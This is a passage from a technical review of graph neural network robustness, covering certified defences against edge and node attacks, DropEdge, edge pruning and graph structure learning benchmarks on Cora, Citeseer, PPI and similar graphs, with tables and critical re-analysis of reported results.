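The last row is consistent with the limit of three additions at a deletion rate of 0.8. Clean accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between the settings that Bojchevski and colleagues compared for features. Edges were harder to certify than features, and added edges were the hardest. They concluded that none of the GNNs they tested was really robust, especially to changes in the graph.

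### Attackers who control whole nodes

An attacker may instead take over a few nodes, such as accounts or papers, and rewrite all their features. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, certify predictions against this by randomly deleting edges with probability $p_d$ and masking all of a node's features with probability $p_a$. The attacker can affect the prediction only in randomized copies of the graph where a message from a controlled node reaches the target. If $\Delta$ is the probability that such a message gets through, the prediction is safe when $P_A - P_B > 2\Delta$. This condition has the same form as the simple bound for added edges.

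Because they know how messages travel through a GNN, Scholten and colleagues can work out $\Delta$ from the graph. For one controlled node that reaches the target by a single route of $k$ links,

$$\Delta = (1-p_a)(1-p_d)^k.$$

One of their settings had $p_d = 0.31$ and $p_a = 0.794$. A neighbour controlled by the attacker can then influence the prediction in 14% of copies, and a controlled node two links away can do so in 10%, or 15% if there is a second, separate two-link route. Removing edges strengthens the certificate because it removes such routes. When the researchers sparsified Cora-ML at test time, from 15,962 directed edges to 14,606, they could certify considerably more predictions against nodes two links away, and accuracy stayed at 80%.

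That is a rare case in which sparser graphs provably give better protection, but the guarantee assumes that the attacker acts after the sparsification and can't interfere with it. It also doesn't cover edges that the attacker adds, which could create any number of new routes. The accuracy of 80% relied on a modification that always gives the model the target's own features, so the certificate doesn't hold if the attacker controls the target. Without edge deletion and with $p_a = 0.85$, the method could certify predictions against at most four controlled nodes, which matches the theoretical limit ($0.85^4$ is just over one half). It needed about 2,000 random copies and 17 seconds on Cora-ML, compared with a million copies and up to 25 minutes for the method of Bojchevski and colleagues.

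### Certificates that need no random sampling

Another approach divides the edges into fixed groups. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) assigns each edge to one of $T$ subgraphs using a hash function, a fixed rule that maps each pair of nodes to a number. Every subgraph keeps all the nodes, and the prediction from each counts as one vote. Adding or deleting an edge changes only one subgraph, so it changes at most one vote and reduces the lead by at most two. A vote of 17 to 3 therefore survives six changed edges, or seven if ties go to the leading class. The guarantee holds with certainty because it doesn't depend on estimated vote shares.

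A second version also handles nodes that an attacker adds. It splits each edge into two directed edges and puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same subgraph. An added node can then influence other nodes' votes in only one subgraph, however many edges it has.

Li and Wang report certified accuracy of about 70% for 200 changed edges. Certified accuracy is the share of nodes that the model classifies correctly and is guaranteed to keep classifying correctly under that many changes. Since 200 changes can reduce a lead by 400 votes, this requires at least 400 subgraphs. A node with four links has neighbours in at most four of these subgraphs and none in at least 396. On a sparse graph like Cora, the result must therefore come almost entirely from the nodes' own features.

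Dense graphs can be divided into more subgraphs without losing much accuracy. On Amazon2M, a graph of 2.4 million products with about 50 edges each, Li and Wang's method with 100 subgraphs had an accuracy of 84.2% on the unchanged graph and a certified accuracy of 83.4% for 20 changed edges.

These guarantees assume that the attack comes after training. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) extends the vote-counting argument to poisoning, where the attacker changes the graph before training. The prediction again stays the same if the number of changes is at most about half the lead in votes.

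### Rebuilding the graph before each vote

Smoothing with many random additions can certify larger budgets, but the added edges far outnumber the real ones. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditVotes*, deleted 60% of Cora-ML's edges and linked 20% of all unconnected pairs of nodes. That added nearly 790,000 edges to a graph that had 7,981, and homophily fell from 0.85 to 0.17. The certified accuracy of a plain GCN was 14.0% for every budget from 0 to 20 added edges. A model might get this score by giving every node the same one of the seven labels, and no attack on the edges could change those predictions.

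Their remedy is to clean each random copy before the GCN classifies it. The best of their three cleaning methods uses only node features to learn from the training graph which pairs of nodes tend to be linked. It then deletes the least likely edges and adds the most likely missing ones, in numbers that match the noise. The proof still holds because it applies to any classifier, and the cleaning step becomes part of the classifier. The same reasoning would allow Jaccard-GCN or a trained pruner inside the vote, although neither has such a guarantee by itself.

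The table gives their results on Cora-ML, with and without this cleaning step. GNNCert is the earlier hash-based method that Li and Wang extended.

| How the copies are made | Budget | Cleaning | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 80% of edges | 20 deleted edges | No | 78.1% | 48.8% |
| Delete 80% of edges | 20 deleted edges | Yes | 79.3% | 61.4% |
| Delete 60%, add 20% of missing edges | 20 added edges | No | 14.0% | 14.0% |
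| Delete 60%, add 20% of missing edges | 20 added edges | Yes | 75.0% | 71.2% |
| GNNCert with 20 subgraphs | 7 changed edges | No | 68.3% | 65.1% |
| GNNCert with 20 subgraphs | 7 changed edges | Yes | 77.0% | 74.2% |

Cleaning clearly helps, but the gain may come mostly from the features. On Citeseer and Pubmed, certified accuracy with cleaning was the same for 20 added edges as for none (70.9% and 80.0%, respectively), as would be expected if the cleaned graphs depended very little on the observed edges. The certified results don't include a network that uses only the features, which is the comparison needed to check this. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that cleaning contributes less when features are missing or uninformative.

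They also discard votes in which the GCN has low confidence, and state a theorem that any such filter preserves the certificate. As stated, the theorem appears too strong. Suppose the deletion rate is 0.9, the filter discards half the copies of the clean graph, and the rest vote 95% to 5%. The theorem would certify this vote against five added edges. As a share of all copies, however, the vote is 47.5% to 2.5%. After the attack, 59% of copies contain none of the added edges. Their votes for the leading class make up 28% of all copies, and their votes for the runner-up make up 1.5%. The other 41% could all pass the filter and vote for the runner-up, which would then win. A safe calculation has to count the discarded copies too. The figures in the table do not include the filter.

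A large certified budget also isn't always desirable. If a paper has only four links, adding twenty edges to papers on another topic could change its correct label. The certificate would then guarantee that the model's prediction stays the same even though the correct label has changed, which Gosch and colleagues call over-robustness.

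## Accuracy on unaltered benchmark graphs

Standard, unaltered benchmark graphs are the natural place to test whether changing edges has a regularising effect. Most papers that introduced edge-changing methods report accuracy gains on them. Some of these gains shrink or disappear when other researchers tune the undefended model, or when a better backbone runs on the original graph.

### DropEdge at different depths

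Rong and colleagues tested DropEdge on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Reddit with five backbones, at depths from 2 to 64 layers (at most 32 on Reddit). Two backbones were the plain GCN and GraphSAGE. The other three have shortcuts that help deep networks train: ResGCN adds each layer's input to its output, JKNet connects every layer directly to the last, and IncepGCN runs stacks of different depths side by side. All the models trained with far more labels than in the standard set-up, using 1,208 labelled papers on Cora instead of 140. The table shows test accuracy on Cora without and with DropEdge. The backbones with shortcuts need at least three layers.

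| Backbone | 2 layers | 8 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.1 → 86.5 | 78.7 → 85.8 | 71.6 → 74.6 |
| GraphSAGE | 87.8 → 88.1 | 84.3 → 87.1 | 31.9 → 32.2 |
| ResGCN | – | 85.4 → 86.9 | 85.1 → 86.8 |
| JKNet | – | 86.7 → 87.8 | 87.1 → 87.6 |
| IncepGCN | – | 86.7 → 88.2 | 87.4 → 87.7 |

DropEdge adds 0.4 points to the GCN's accuracy at two layers and 7.1 at eight. The larger gain only recovers accuracy lost by adding layers, since the eight-layer GCN with DropEdge is still slightly less accurate than the plain two-layer one. The best result in the table, 88.2%, is 0.4 points above a plain two-layer GraphSAGE, a difference of four of the 1,000 test papers. It used a drop rate of 0.95, which leaves about 271 of Cora's edges in each epoch. A network trained on so few edges rarely combines information from distant papers during training, so regularisation explains its accuracy better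 than depth does.

The largest gains from DropEdge come from networks that had failed to train without it. On Citeseer, Rong and colleagues report an average gain of 13.5 points at 64 layers. Without DropEdge, the GCN, ResGCN and GraphSAGE scored 44.6%, 21.2% and 16.9% at that depth, while JKNet and IncepGCN scored 76.7% and 79.0%. JKNet and IncepGCN never exceeded 80.5% with DropEdge at any depth, so almost all of the average gain must come from the other three.

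The reported average gain for two-layer models on Citeseer, 0.9 points, looks too low. The GCN gained 2.8 points and GraphSAGE 1.6, an average of 2.2. Dividing their sum by five gives 0.9, but only these two backbones have a two-layer version.

Whether DropEdge improves accuracy on Citeseer depends on the baseline. Rong and colleagues' best GCN with DropEdge scored 79.2%. Their own two-layer GCN without it scored 75.9%, but when they compared DropEdge with earlier methods, they used another team's figure of 79.3% for a plain GCN. On Reddit, where 152,410 labelled posts leave less room for overfitting, DropEdge raised the two-layer GCN's accuracy from 96.11% to 96.13%.

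The experiments used one fixed random seed, so they don't show how much results vary across runs. According to the main text, the researchers chose settings by validation accuracy, but according to the appendix, they tried 200 random settings per model and reported the best test accuracy. Choosing by test accuracy would inflate every score and favour models whose results vary more between settings. DropEdge raised accuracy in nearly every comparison, which would be unlikely if it had no effect, but it also gave the researchers an extra setting to tune.

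### The same methods in two papers

The papers that introduced NeuralSparse and PTDNet both compare their methods with DropEdge and an undefended model, and both average ten runs. They use the standard 140 training labels on Cora. Both also test on PPI, a set of protein-interaction graphs from different human tissues. A protein can have several of PPI's 121 labels, so both papers report the micro-F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed labels into one percentage. Both include GAT, the graph attention network, as a backbone; it learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

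| Graph and backbone | Experiments | Plain | DropEdge | NeuralSparse | PTDNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | NeuralSparse paper | 81.0 ± 2.7 | 82.8 ± 3.5 | 83.7 ± 1.4 | – |
| Cora, GCN | PTDNet paper | 81.1 ± 1.5 | 80.9 ± 3.5 | 82.1 ± 1.4 | 82.8 ± 2.6 |
| Cora, GAT | NeuralSparse paper | 82.1 ± 4.3 | 78.9 ± 3.9 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | – |
| Cora, GAT | PTDNet paper | 83.0 ± 0.7 | 83.2 ± 4.0 | 83.4 ± 1.5 | 84.4 ± 2.3 |
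| PPI, GCN | NeuralSparse paper | 53.2 ± 2.4 | 54.8 ± 4.1 | 65.1 ± 1.4 | – |
| PPI, GCN | PTDNet paper | 66.0 ± 2.4 | 60.6 ± 4.1 | 65.1 ± 1.4 | 80.3 ± 0.8 |
| PPI, GAT | NeuralSparse paper | 97.3 ± 3.0 | 85.1 ± 3.0 | 98.6 ± 1.5 | – |
| PPI, GAT | PTDNet paper | 97.3 ± 1.2 | 85.0 ± 3.8 | 92.1 ± 1.8 | 98.0 ± 2.2 |

On Cora, DropEdge raises the GCN's accuracy by 1.8 points in one paper and lowers it by 0.2 in the other. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the ten runs, the 1.8-point gain has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it could easily be chance. NeuralSparse's own paper reports a gain of 2.7 points over the plain GCN, with a standard error of about 1.0, which is less likely to be chance. When Luo and colleagues tested NeuralSparse, the gain was 1.0 point. PTDNet's gain was 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.9.

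These errors cover only the randomness of training. Every run on Cora uses the same 140 labelled papers and the same 1,000 test papers, and a different choice of papers could change the ranking of methods whose accuracies differ by a point or two.

The effect of DropEdge on GAT is much clearer on PPI, where both papers report a drop in score from 97.3% to about 85%, far more than the spread between runs can explain. PPI has 44,906 training nodes, so a regulariser has less overfitting to prevent, and removing edges may just discard useful information.

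The GCN results on PPI are much harder to interpret, because the two plain baselines are 12.8 points apart. NeuralSparse's score and spread are the same in both papers, which suggests that Luo and colleagues reused the result. That score is 11.9 points above the first baseline but 0.9 below the second. PTDNet's gain of 14.3 points is large against either baseline, but a GCN with PTDNet still scores 17 points below a plain GAT. For the best accuracy on PPI, changing the backbone would therefore work better than pruning the graph.

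The gains on Reddit also depend on the baseline. In the NeuralSparse experiments, the plain GCN scored 92.2%, DropEdge raised this to 96.1% and NeuralSparse to 96.6%. Rong and colleagues used the same numbers of training, validation and test posts, but their plain two-layer GCN already scored 96.1%. Against that baseline, DropEdge's gain disappears and NeuralSparse's shrinks from 4.4 percentage points to 0.5.

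For the two methods that prune by graph structure alone, the NeuralSparse paper reports the better of the two scores for each backbone and dataset. That score was always lower than the plain model's, so making a graph sparser evidently does not improve accuracy by itself. On Cora, the GCN's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 78.0%.

### Higher drop rates on heterophilous graphs

Singh and colleagues measured how accuracy changes as the drop rate rises. They trained GCNs and GATs with 2, 4, 6 and 8 layers at ten rates from 0 to 0.9, with five runs each, and kept the learning rate and most other settings fixed. They turned dropping off for testing. For each depth they computed the rank correlation between drop rate and test accuracy, which is +1 if accuracy always rises with the rate and −1 if it always falls, and averaged the correlations over the four depths.

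Besides Cora and Citeseer, the experiments used three heterophilous graphs. Chameleon and Squirrel consist of Wikipedia pages, and the task is to predict how much traffic each page gets. TwitchDE links German users of the streaming site Twitch, and the task is to predict whether they use explicit language.

| Method and backbone | Cora | Citeseer | Chameleon | Squirrel | TwitchDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
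| DropEdge, GCN | +0.40 | +0.45 | −0.72 | −0.61 | −0.51 |
| DropEdge, GAT | +0.55 | +0.55 | −0.24 | −0.64 | −0.39 |
| DropNode, GCN | −0.32 | −0.66 | −0.86 | −0.79 | −0.47 |
| Dropout, GCN | +0.03 | −0.31 | −0.61 | −0.47 | −0.30 |
| Dropout, GAT | +0.12 | −0.11 | −0.84 | −0.55 | −0.40 |

With DropEdge, dropping more edges consistently goes with higher accuracy on the two citation graphs and lower accuracy on the other three. A rank correlation gives only the direction of a trend, so even a strong one can reflect a small change in accuracy. Singh and colleagues discarded GAT runs that did no better on the test set than always guessing the largest class. If such failures were more common at some drop rates than others, the GAT correlations would be misleading.

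They explain the pattern by their theorem that DropEdge weakens the influence of distant nodes, and treat the heterophilous graphs as tasks that need distant information. To test the simpler explanation that too much regularisation kept the models from learning the training data, they plotted the training accuracy of their GCNs on these graphs. It rose with the drop rate while test accuracy fell, which rules out ordinary underfitting. They conclude that the models overfit to information from nearby nodes.

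That conclusion depends on heterophily being a fair proxy for long-range dependence, and two toy graphs give good reason to doubt that it is. Direct neighbours are enough to separate the classes in Ma, Shah and colleagues' heterophilous graph, while Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica's homophilous graph requires information from distant nodes. A better test would compare results at different depths, which correlations averaged over all four depths can't do. If distant nodes mattered on Chameleon, a plain model should improve as it gets deeper, and dropping edges should harm deep models more than shallow ones.

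The other rows of the table also weaken the explanation. Ordinary dropout removes no edges, but its correlations are negative on all three heterophilous graphs, and for GAT on Chameleon its correlation is far more negative than DropEdge's. According to Singh and colleagues' own formulas, DropNode leaves the expected influence of distant nodes unchanged, but its correlation is negative in every case, including on Cora. They suggest that high rates of DropNode still make it hard for models to learn from large neighbourhoods in practice.

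A mismatch between training and testing could produce the same pattern without any long-range effect. Nodes in Chameleon have about 16 links on average. By Singh and colleagues' formula for a plain-average layer, the features of a node with 16 links have a weight of 0.06 in its own average on the full graph, and a mean weight of 0.49 at a drop rate of 0.9. The model can therefore learn to rely on a node's own features, which may make training nodes easier to memorise, but at test time its input is mostly the neighbours' features. This should do less harm on Cora, where neighbours usually share a topic. The training-accuracy check doesn't distinguish this explanation from the long-range one.

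### Structure learning with equal tuning

Because earlier papers disagreed, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared thirteen structure-learning methods on ten graphs under common conditions in *OpenGSL*. They gave every method the same search budget and splits on each graph, and averaged ten runs. The table shows some of their results. Most figures are accuracies, but Minesweeper has two very unequal classes, so its column gives the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other (50% for guessing). SLAPS ignores the original edges and builds a new graph. A dash means that a method ran out of memory or took more than 24 hours.

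| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Minesweeper | BlogCatalog | Flickr | Roman-empire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.0 | 71.3 | 79.0 | 78.3 | 76.1 | 61.6 | 70.4 |
| Pro-GNN | 80.3 | 71.4 | 79.4 | 51.4 | 73.4 | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| LDS | 84.1 | 75.2 | – | – | 77.1 | – | – |
| IDGL | 84.2 | 73.3 | 82.8 | 50.0 | 89.7 | 86.0 | 47.1 |
| GRCN | 84.6 | 72.3 | 79.3 | 72.6 | 76.1 | 59.3 | 44.4 |
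| SUBLIME | 83.3 | 72.4 | 80.6 | 49.9 | 95.3 | 88.7 | 63.9 |
| STABLE | 83.3 | 71.0 | 81.5 | 70.8 | 71.8 | 51.4 | 41.0 |
| SLAPS | 72.3 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 50.9 | 91.7 | 83.9 | 65.4 |

With equal tuning, IDGL, GRCN and SUBLIME still beat the GCN on all three citation graphs, by 0.3 to 3.8 points. The same methods can do much worse on other graphs. IDGL and SUBLIME are no better than guessing on Minesweeper, and no method matches the GCN on Roman-empire, where only 5% of edges join nodes of the same class. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Roman-empire's edges follow informative patterns, and that methods that aim for homophily destroy these patterns.

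Pro-GNN, the best-known defence of the group, scores 1.7 points below the GCN on Cora and 14 points below it on Roman-empire. On Citeseer it leads by 0.01 points before rounding. Using it on a clean graph may therefore lower accuracy. It also took 190 times as long as the GCN on Cora.

The most impressive gains are on BlogCatalog and Flickr, two social networks with homophily of 0.40 and 0.24. SUBLIME beats the GCN by 19 points on BlogCatalog and 27 on Flickr. But SLAPS, which doesn't use the original edges, also beats the GCN by a wide margin on both, so the original edges seem to be a poor basis for a GCN's averaging.

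A different backbone can solve much of that problem without changing the graph. Zhou and colleagues also ran GPRGNN, which learns how much weight to give a node itself and its neighbours at each distance. With the original edges, it scored 93.8% on BlogCatalog, only 1.5 points below SUBLIME, and 83.5% on Cora, about a point below GRCN, the best of the thirteen methods there. Comparing structure learning only with a plain GCN can therefore make it look necessary when another GNN would have done nearly as well. Such a comparison can also mislead when it leaves out a network that uses no edges, as Li and colleagues' result for SUBLIME on Wisconsin showed.

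### What the learned graphs contain

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the learned graphs were better in themselves by training other models on them from scratch. On Cora, a GCN trained on GRCN's graph scored 84.0%, up from 82.0% on the original. Two simpler models improved much more. Label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges and uses no features, rose from 60.3% to 79.0%. LINK, which classifies each node using only the list of nodes it links to, rose from 50.1% to 81.8%.

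Zhou and colleagues take this as strong evidence that learned graphs generalise to other models. It is weaker evidence that structure learning removes noise, because GRCN uses the papers' words to decide which nodes to link. Its graph therefore contains information from the words, which LINK can use without seeing the words themselves. The original citations don't have this advantage, even if they contain no noise. The benefit also depends on the model. On BlogCatalog, the graph learned by GEN, a method that tries to raise homophily, increased the GCN's accuracy by 14 points but reduced GPRGNN's by 3.

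If structure learning worked by removing cross-label edges, the methods with the most homophilous graphs should be the most accurate. Zhou and colleagues tested this by correlating the two across methods, separately for nine of their graphs:

| Graph | Correlation between learned homophily and performance |
|---|---|
| Flickr | 0.87 |
| BlogCatalog | 0.86 |
| Pubmed | 0.62 |
| Minesweeper | 0.50 |
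| Cora | 0.29 |
| Amazon-ratings | −0.11 |
| Roman-empire | −0.25 |
| Citeseer | −0.50 |
| Wiki-cooc | −0.84 |

Each correlation is based on at most thirteen methods, so the values in the middle of the table could be due to chance. The strongest positive and negative correlations are harder to attribute to chance. On the heterophilous graphs, most methods raised homophily considerably, and this accompanied much higher accuracy on BlogCatalog and Flickr but lower accuracy on Wiki-cooc. On the homophilous graphs, homophily fell or barely changed.

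Li and colleagues' measurements for Cora support the same conclusion. LDS, GRCN, STABLE, IDGL and SUBLIME all learned graphs less homophilous than the original, yet all five beat the GCN in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained the methods separately and the homophily figures ignore edge weights. Still, these gains can't come simply from deleting edges between nodes with different labels.

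### Taking the learned graph away

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Structure Learning For Graph Neural Networks*, went further and asked whether the learned graph contributes anything at all. (They are a different team from the one that introduced NeuralSparse.) Most structure-learning methods first compute a representation of each node, which Zheng and colleagues call the base, and then link nodes whose bases are similar. A GNN may then average the base over the new links. Let $B$ be the base, $B'$ the averaged version and $Y$ the labels. Their theorem states that

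$$I(Y;B') \le I(Y;B),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The idea is that the new links come from $B$ in the first place, so averaging over them can't add information that $B$ lacked.

A second theorem connects this to accuracy, which is at most $(I(Y;H)+\log 2)/\log C$ for $C$ classes and node representations $H$. For example, if the representations carry one bit of information about seven equally common classes, no classifier can exceed $2/\log_2 7$, or 71%.

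The theorems limit what a perfect classifier can achieve, and a real one may fall well short of that limit. The layers of an ordinary neural network also add no information, since each computes its output from its input alone, but they make the information easier to learn from. Averaging over similar nodes could help in the same way, especially with few labels. Zheng and colleagues also state that their argument doesn't extend to methods that optimise the graph directly, such as Pro-GNN.

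They therefore ran two sets of experiments. In one, they added structure learning to four standard GNNs on 14 graphs, using half the nodes for training. They varied the base, how the graph was built and how it was combined with the original. They also let the plain models use the same bases as input, which makes the test fairer than most because gains from pretraining a base are not attributed to structure learning. The plain GCN had an average rank of 1.4 among the variants, while the best version with a learned graph had 4.3.

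In the other set, they removed the learned graph from eight published methods. One version used the original graph instead, and another replaced the graph convolutions on the learned graph with ordinary layers that don't average over neighbours. Accuracy for three of the eight methods is shown here in per cent.

| Method and graph | Learned graph | Original graph instead | Ordinary layers instead |
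|---|---|---|---|
| GRCN, Cora | 83.8 ± 0.3 | 81.7 ± 1.1 | 79.4 |
| GRCN, Citeseer | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 69.6 ± 1.3 | 71.4 |
| GRCN, Pubmed | 78.8 ± 0.3 | 79.1 ± 0.3 | 78.1 |
| IDGL, Cora | 84.4 ± 0.5 | 82.4 ± 0.5 | 83.2 |
| IDGL, Citeseer | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 73.1 ± 0.5 | 72.6 |
| IDGL, Pubmed | 76.6 ± 1.6 | 73.5 ± 1.9 | 79.2 |
| GEN, Cora | 81.7 ± 0.9 | 82.2 ± 0.4 | 80.2 |
| GEN, Citeseer | 73.2 ± 0.6 | 71.5 ± 0.3 | 73.5 |

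Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that removing structure learning doesn't reduce performance is too strong for these results. On Cora, GRCN and IDGL each lost about two points when the original graph replaced the learned one, and GRCN lost nearly three on Citeseer. In other cases the learned graph didn't help or even reduced accuracy. NodeFormer, another of the eight methods, improved from 56.5% to 68.4% on Roman-empire when it used the original graph. Using the learned graph is also slower. IDGL took 123 seconds on Cora with it and 13 seconds without it.

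Several scores for the complete methods, including GEN's on Cora, have the same mean and spread as those in *OpenGSL*, so the two studies are not fully independent. Other scores can differ widely. On Pubmed, IDGL scored 82.8% in Zhou and colleagues' tests and 76.6% in Zheng and colleagues'. The first score is nearly four points above Zhou and colleagues' GCN, and the second is more than two points below it.

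The number of labels may explain why structure learning helps in some of these experiments and not in others. It didn't help when Zheng and colleagues added it to standard GNNs and trained on half of all nodes. The losses for GRCN and IDGL on Cora come from the split with 140 labels, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that structure learning does especially well when labels are scarce. A direct test would remove the learned graph from the same method at several label rates and keep the tuning budget constant.

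## Tests with random edges added or removed

Researchers add random edges to a graph, or delete existing ones at random, and measure how far accuracy falls. They do this because nobody has marked which edges in an unaltered benchmark are noise, so accuracy on that benchmark can't show directly whether a method removes noise. If a method works by removing noise, its advantage over an undefended model should grow as more random edges are added.

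### Up to 20,000 random links in Cora

Luo and colleagues added between 1,000 and 20,000 edges to Cora, connecting random pairs of papers that were not already linked. They compared PTDNet, which learns a gate for every edge, with DropEdge, NeuralSparse and an undefended model, using GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT as backbones.

Most of these links join papers on different topics. Cora's seven topics contain 818, 426, 418, 351, 298, 217 and 180 papers. A topic with $n$ papers has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which gives 657,055 same-topic pairs out of 3,665,278. After leaving out the pairs that already have a link, about 82% of the possible new links are cross-label. The expected make-up of the noisy graph is therefore:

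| Random links added | All edges | Cross-label edges | Cross-label share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,429 | 1,011 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 6,429 | 1,833 | 29% |
| 3,000 | 8,429 | 3,476 | 41% |
| 5,000 | 10,429 | 5,119 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 15,429 | 9,228 | 60% |
| 20,000 | 25,429 | 17,445 | 69% |

With 20,000 random links added, PTDNet's accuracy was higher than the plain model's by 37.4% for GCN, 13.4% for GraphSAGE and 16.1% for GAT. On the unaltered graph, its advantage was 1% to 2%. The gain grows with the noise, and *Informative Graph Structure Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern for a newer method.

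These are relative gains, not percentage points. PTDNet with a GCN scored 82.8% on the unaltered graph. If it scored no higher on the noisy graph, the plain GCN scored at most 60.3% there, and PTDNet led by at most 22.5 points.

DropEdge was less accurate than the plain backbone in most cases, as one might expect, since it restores every random link at test time. These results suggest that the extra weight DropEdge gives a node's own features during training didn't help, even on a graph this noisy.

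NeuralSparse beat the plain backbones but not PTDNet. Luo and colleagues blame its limit of $k$ edges per node, but that explanation isn't obviously right. With 20,000 random links, the average paper has about 19 neighbours, of which only six share its topic. A limit of five, which the NeuralSparse paper used for Cora, would suit such a graph well if the scoring network could pick the right five.

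An average over all papers also obscures which papers are harmed most. Each paper gains about 15 random neighbours. For a paper in the smallest topic, on average one of these shares its topic and between four and five come from the largest topic. Even counting the three or so genuine same-topic links it usually has, the paper ends up with slightly more neighbours from the largest topic than from its own. A paper in the largest topic gains extra neighbours from its own topic.

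The Cora test does not include a network that uses no edges. Such a network scored 55.1% in Kipf and Welling's experiments, and adding random edges could not lower that score. A pruner that deleted nearly every edge would therefore also gain on the plain GCN as noise increased, even if it could not distinguish good edges from bad ones. Luo and colleagues included an edge-free network in a test on a very dense synthetic graph. A plain GCN with four or more layers did worse than that network, while PTDNet did better than both, so PTDNet must have kept some useful edges.

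### Whether the gates find the right edges

Luo and colleagues obtained more direct evidence from a synthetic graph whose labels they knew. It had 1,018 nodes in five classes, 30 features per node and 4,945 edges. They made nodes whose features better indicated their class more likely to link to other classes, so a model had to combine features and edges to do well.

On this graph, PTDNet's gates learned to give cross-label edges a lower average weight than same-label edges, even around test nodes, whose labels were not used in training. Under DropEdge, the two averages stayed about the same.

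The conditions were favourable, though, because the model trained on the labels of 60% of the nodes, compared with about 5% in Cora's standard set-up. With so few labels, PTDNet may separate the edges less well on Cora.

### How much to prune

Luo and colleagues tuned PTDNet's two penalties separately, each with the other switched off, on four synthetic graphs with different shares of same-label edges.

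| Share of same-label edges | Best weight on the number of edges | Best weight on the nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The 1.0 may be a misprint for 0.1, which would fit the other values better. A similar error appears elsewhere in the paper, where a setting labelled 0.09 in the figure is given as 0.9. Either way, the best weight on the number of edges rises at least tenfold from the cleanest graph to the noisiest. On the real Cora and Citeseer graphs, accuracy rose and then fell as either penalty increased.

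NeuralSparse has the same difficulty with its limit $k$. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the method, varied $k$ on a transaction graph of 95,544 organisations with about 20 links each on average, where the task is to identify promising investments. Performance peaked at an intermediate $k$. They argue that a low limit discards useful neighbours, while a high one lets in irrelevant neighbours that the model overfits to.

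Their two-class illustration is an extreme case. Red and blue nodes have two features each, drawn from overlapping Gaussian distributions, and every node links to ten others chosen at random. The edges carry no information about colour, and a two-layer GCN fails to learn a good boundary.

Suppose a node averages its own features with those of ten random neighbours. About half of the neighbours come from each class, so they add nothing to the expected difference between red and blue nodes. That difference shrinks to 1/11 of its original size, while the random spread shrinks only to about $1/\sqrt{11}$, or 30%. Relative to the spread, the gap between the classes is therefore about 3.3 times smaller than in the raw features.

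Zheng and colleagues' plots show a clearer boundary after NeuralSparse than after DropEdge. But deleting every edge would work best on this graph, and NeuralSparse can't do that because it keeps at least one neighbour for each node. The clearer boundary is also weak evidence of better predictions. Averaging a node with neighbours that resemble it makes the clusters tighter, but random neighbours carry no information about which cluster an ambiguous node belongs to.

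The right amount of pruning thus ranges from almost no edges to all of them, depending on the noise level, which users rarely know. But on the transaction graph, the curve for $k$ had a similar shape on validation and test data, so a user could have chosen a good value without measuring the noise. This works only if the edges around the validation nodes are as noisy as those around the nodes to be classified. If the graph gets noisier after tuning, the chosen setting will prune too little.

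### Repairing the graph by adding links

Goel and Kanniainen (2026), in *Topology-Aware Gaussian Graph Repair for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, tested this situation directly. They chose their method's settings on the unaltered graph and kept them for every kind and level of noise. Their method, TAGR, changes the graph once, before training:

1. For each node, it looks for unlinked nodes with similar features and adds weighted links to the best few. The weight depends on $\exp(-\delta_{ij}^2/\sigma_i\sigma_j)$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is one minus the cosine similarity of nodes $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma_i$ is the distance from $i$ to one of its nearest neighbours in feature space. Two nodes thus count as close if they are close by the standards of their surroundings.
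2. It multiplies the weight of each existing edge by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The factor is higher if the two ends have similar features and share neighbours. No existing edge disappears.

Before training, Goel and Kanniainen either added random edges equal to 50% or 90% of the original number or deleted 25% or 50% of the edges. Every method received the same noisy graphs. The table gives average accuracy over five runs with a GCN backbone. "Learned repair" is a model, based on work by Dai and colleagues, that trains a separate module to remove and add edges.

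| Graph | Method | Unaltered | 50% added | 90% added | 25% deleted | 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Plain GCN | 79.9 | 72.6 | 67.9 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| Cora | TAGR | 80.5 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 79.6 | 75.2 |
| Cora | Learned repair | 79.3 | 76.5 | 74.8 | 77.7 | 74.4 |
| Citeseer | Plain GCN | 65.9 | 60.7 | 56.5 | 65.3 | 61.9 |
| Citeseer | TAGR | 68.0 | 63.8 | 61.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| Citeseer | Learned repair | 67.8 | 66.8 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 64.8 |
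| Pubmed | Plain GCN | 76.5 | 70.0 | 68.1 | 74.4 | 73.1 |
| Pubmed | TAGR | 76.5 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 75.2 | 73.5 |
| Pubmed | Learned repair | 67.2 | 67.1 | 67.4 | 66.3 | 65.5 |

TAGR helps in nearly every noisy setting without lowering accuracy on the unaltered graphs. Most of its gain comes from the new links, which seem to outweigh the noise rather than remove it. Goel and Kanniainen also ran a version that adds links but leaves the existing edges alone, and TAGR never beat it by more than 0.8 points with a GCN on these graphs or on Cora-ML. Weakening suspicious edges therefore contributed little, even when almost half the edges in Cora were cross-label.

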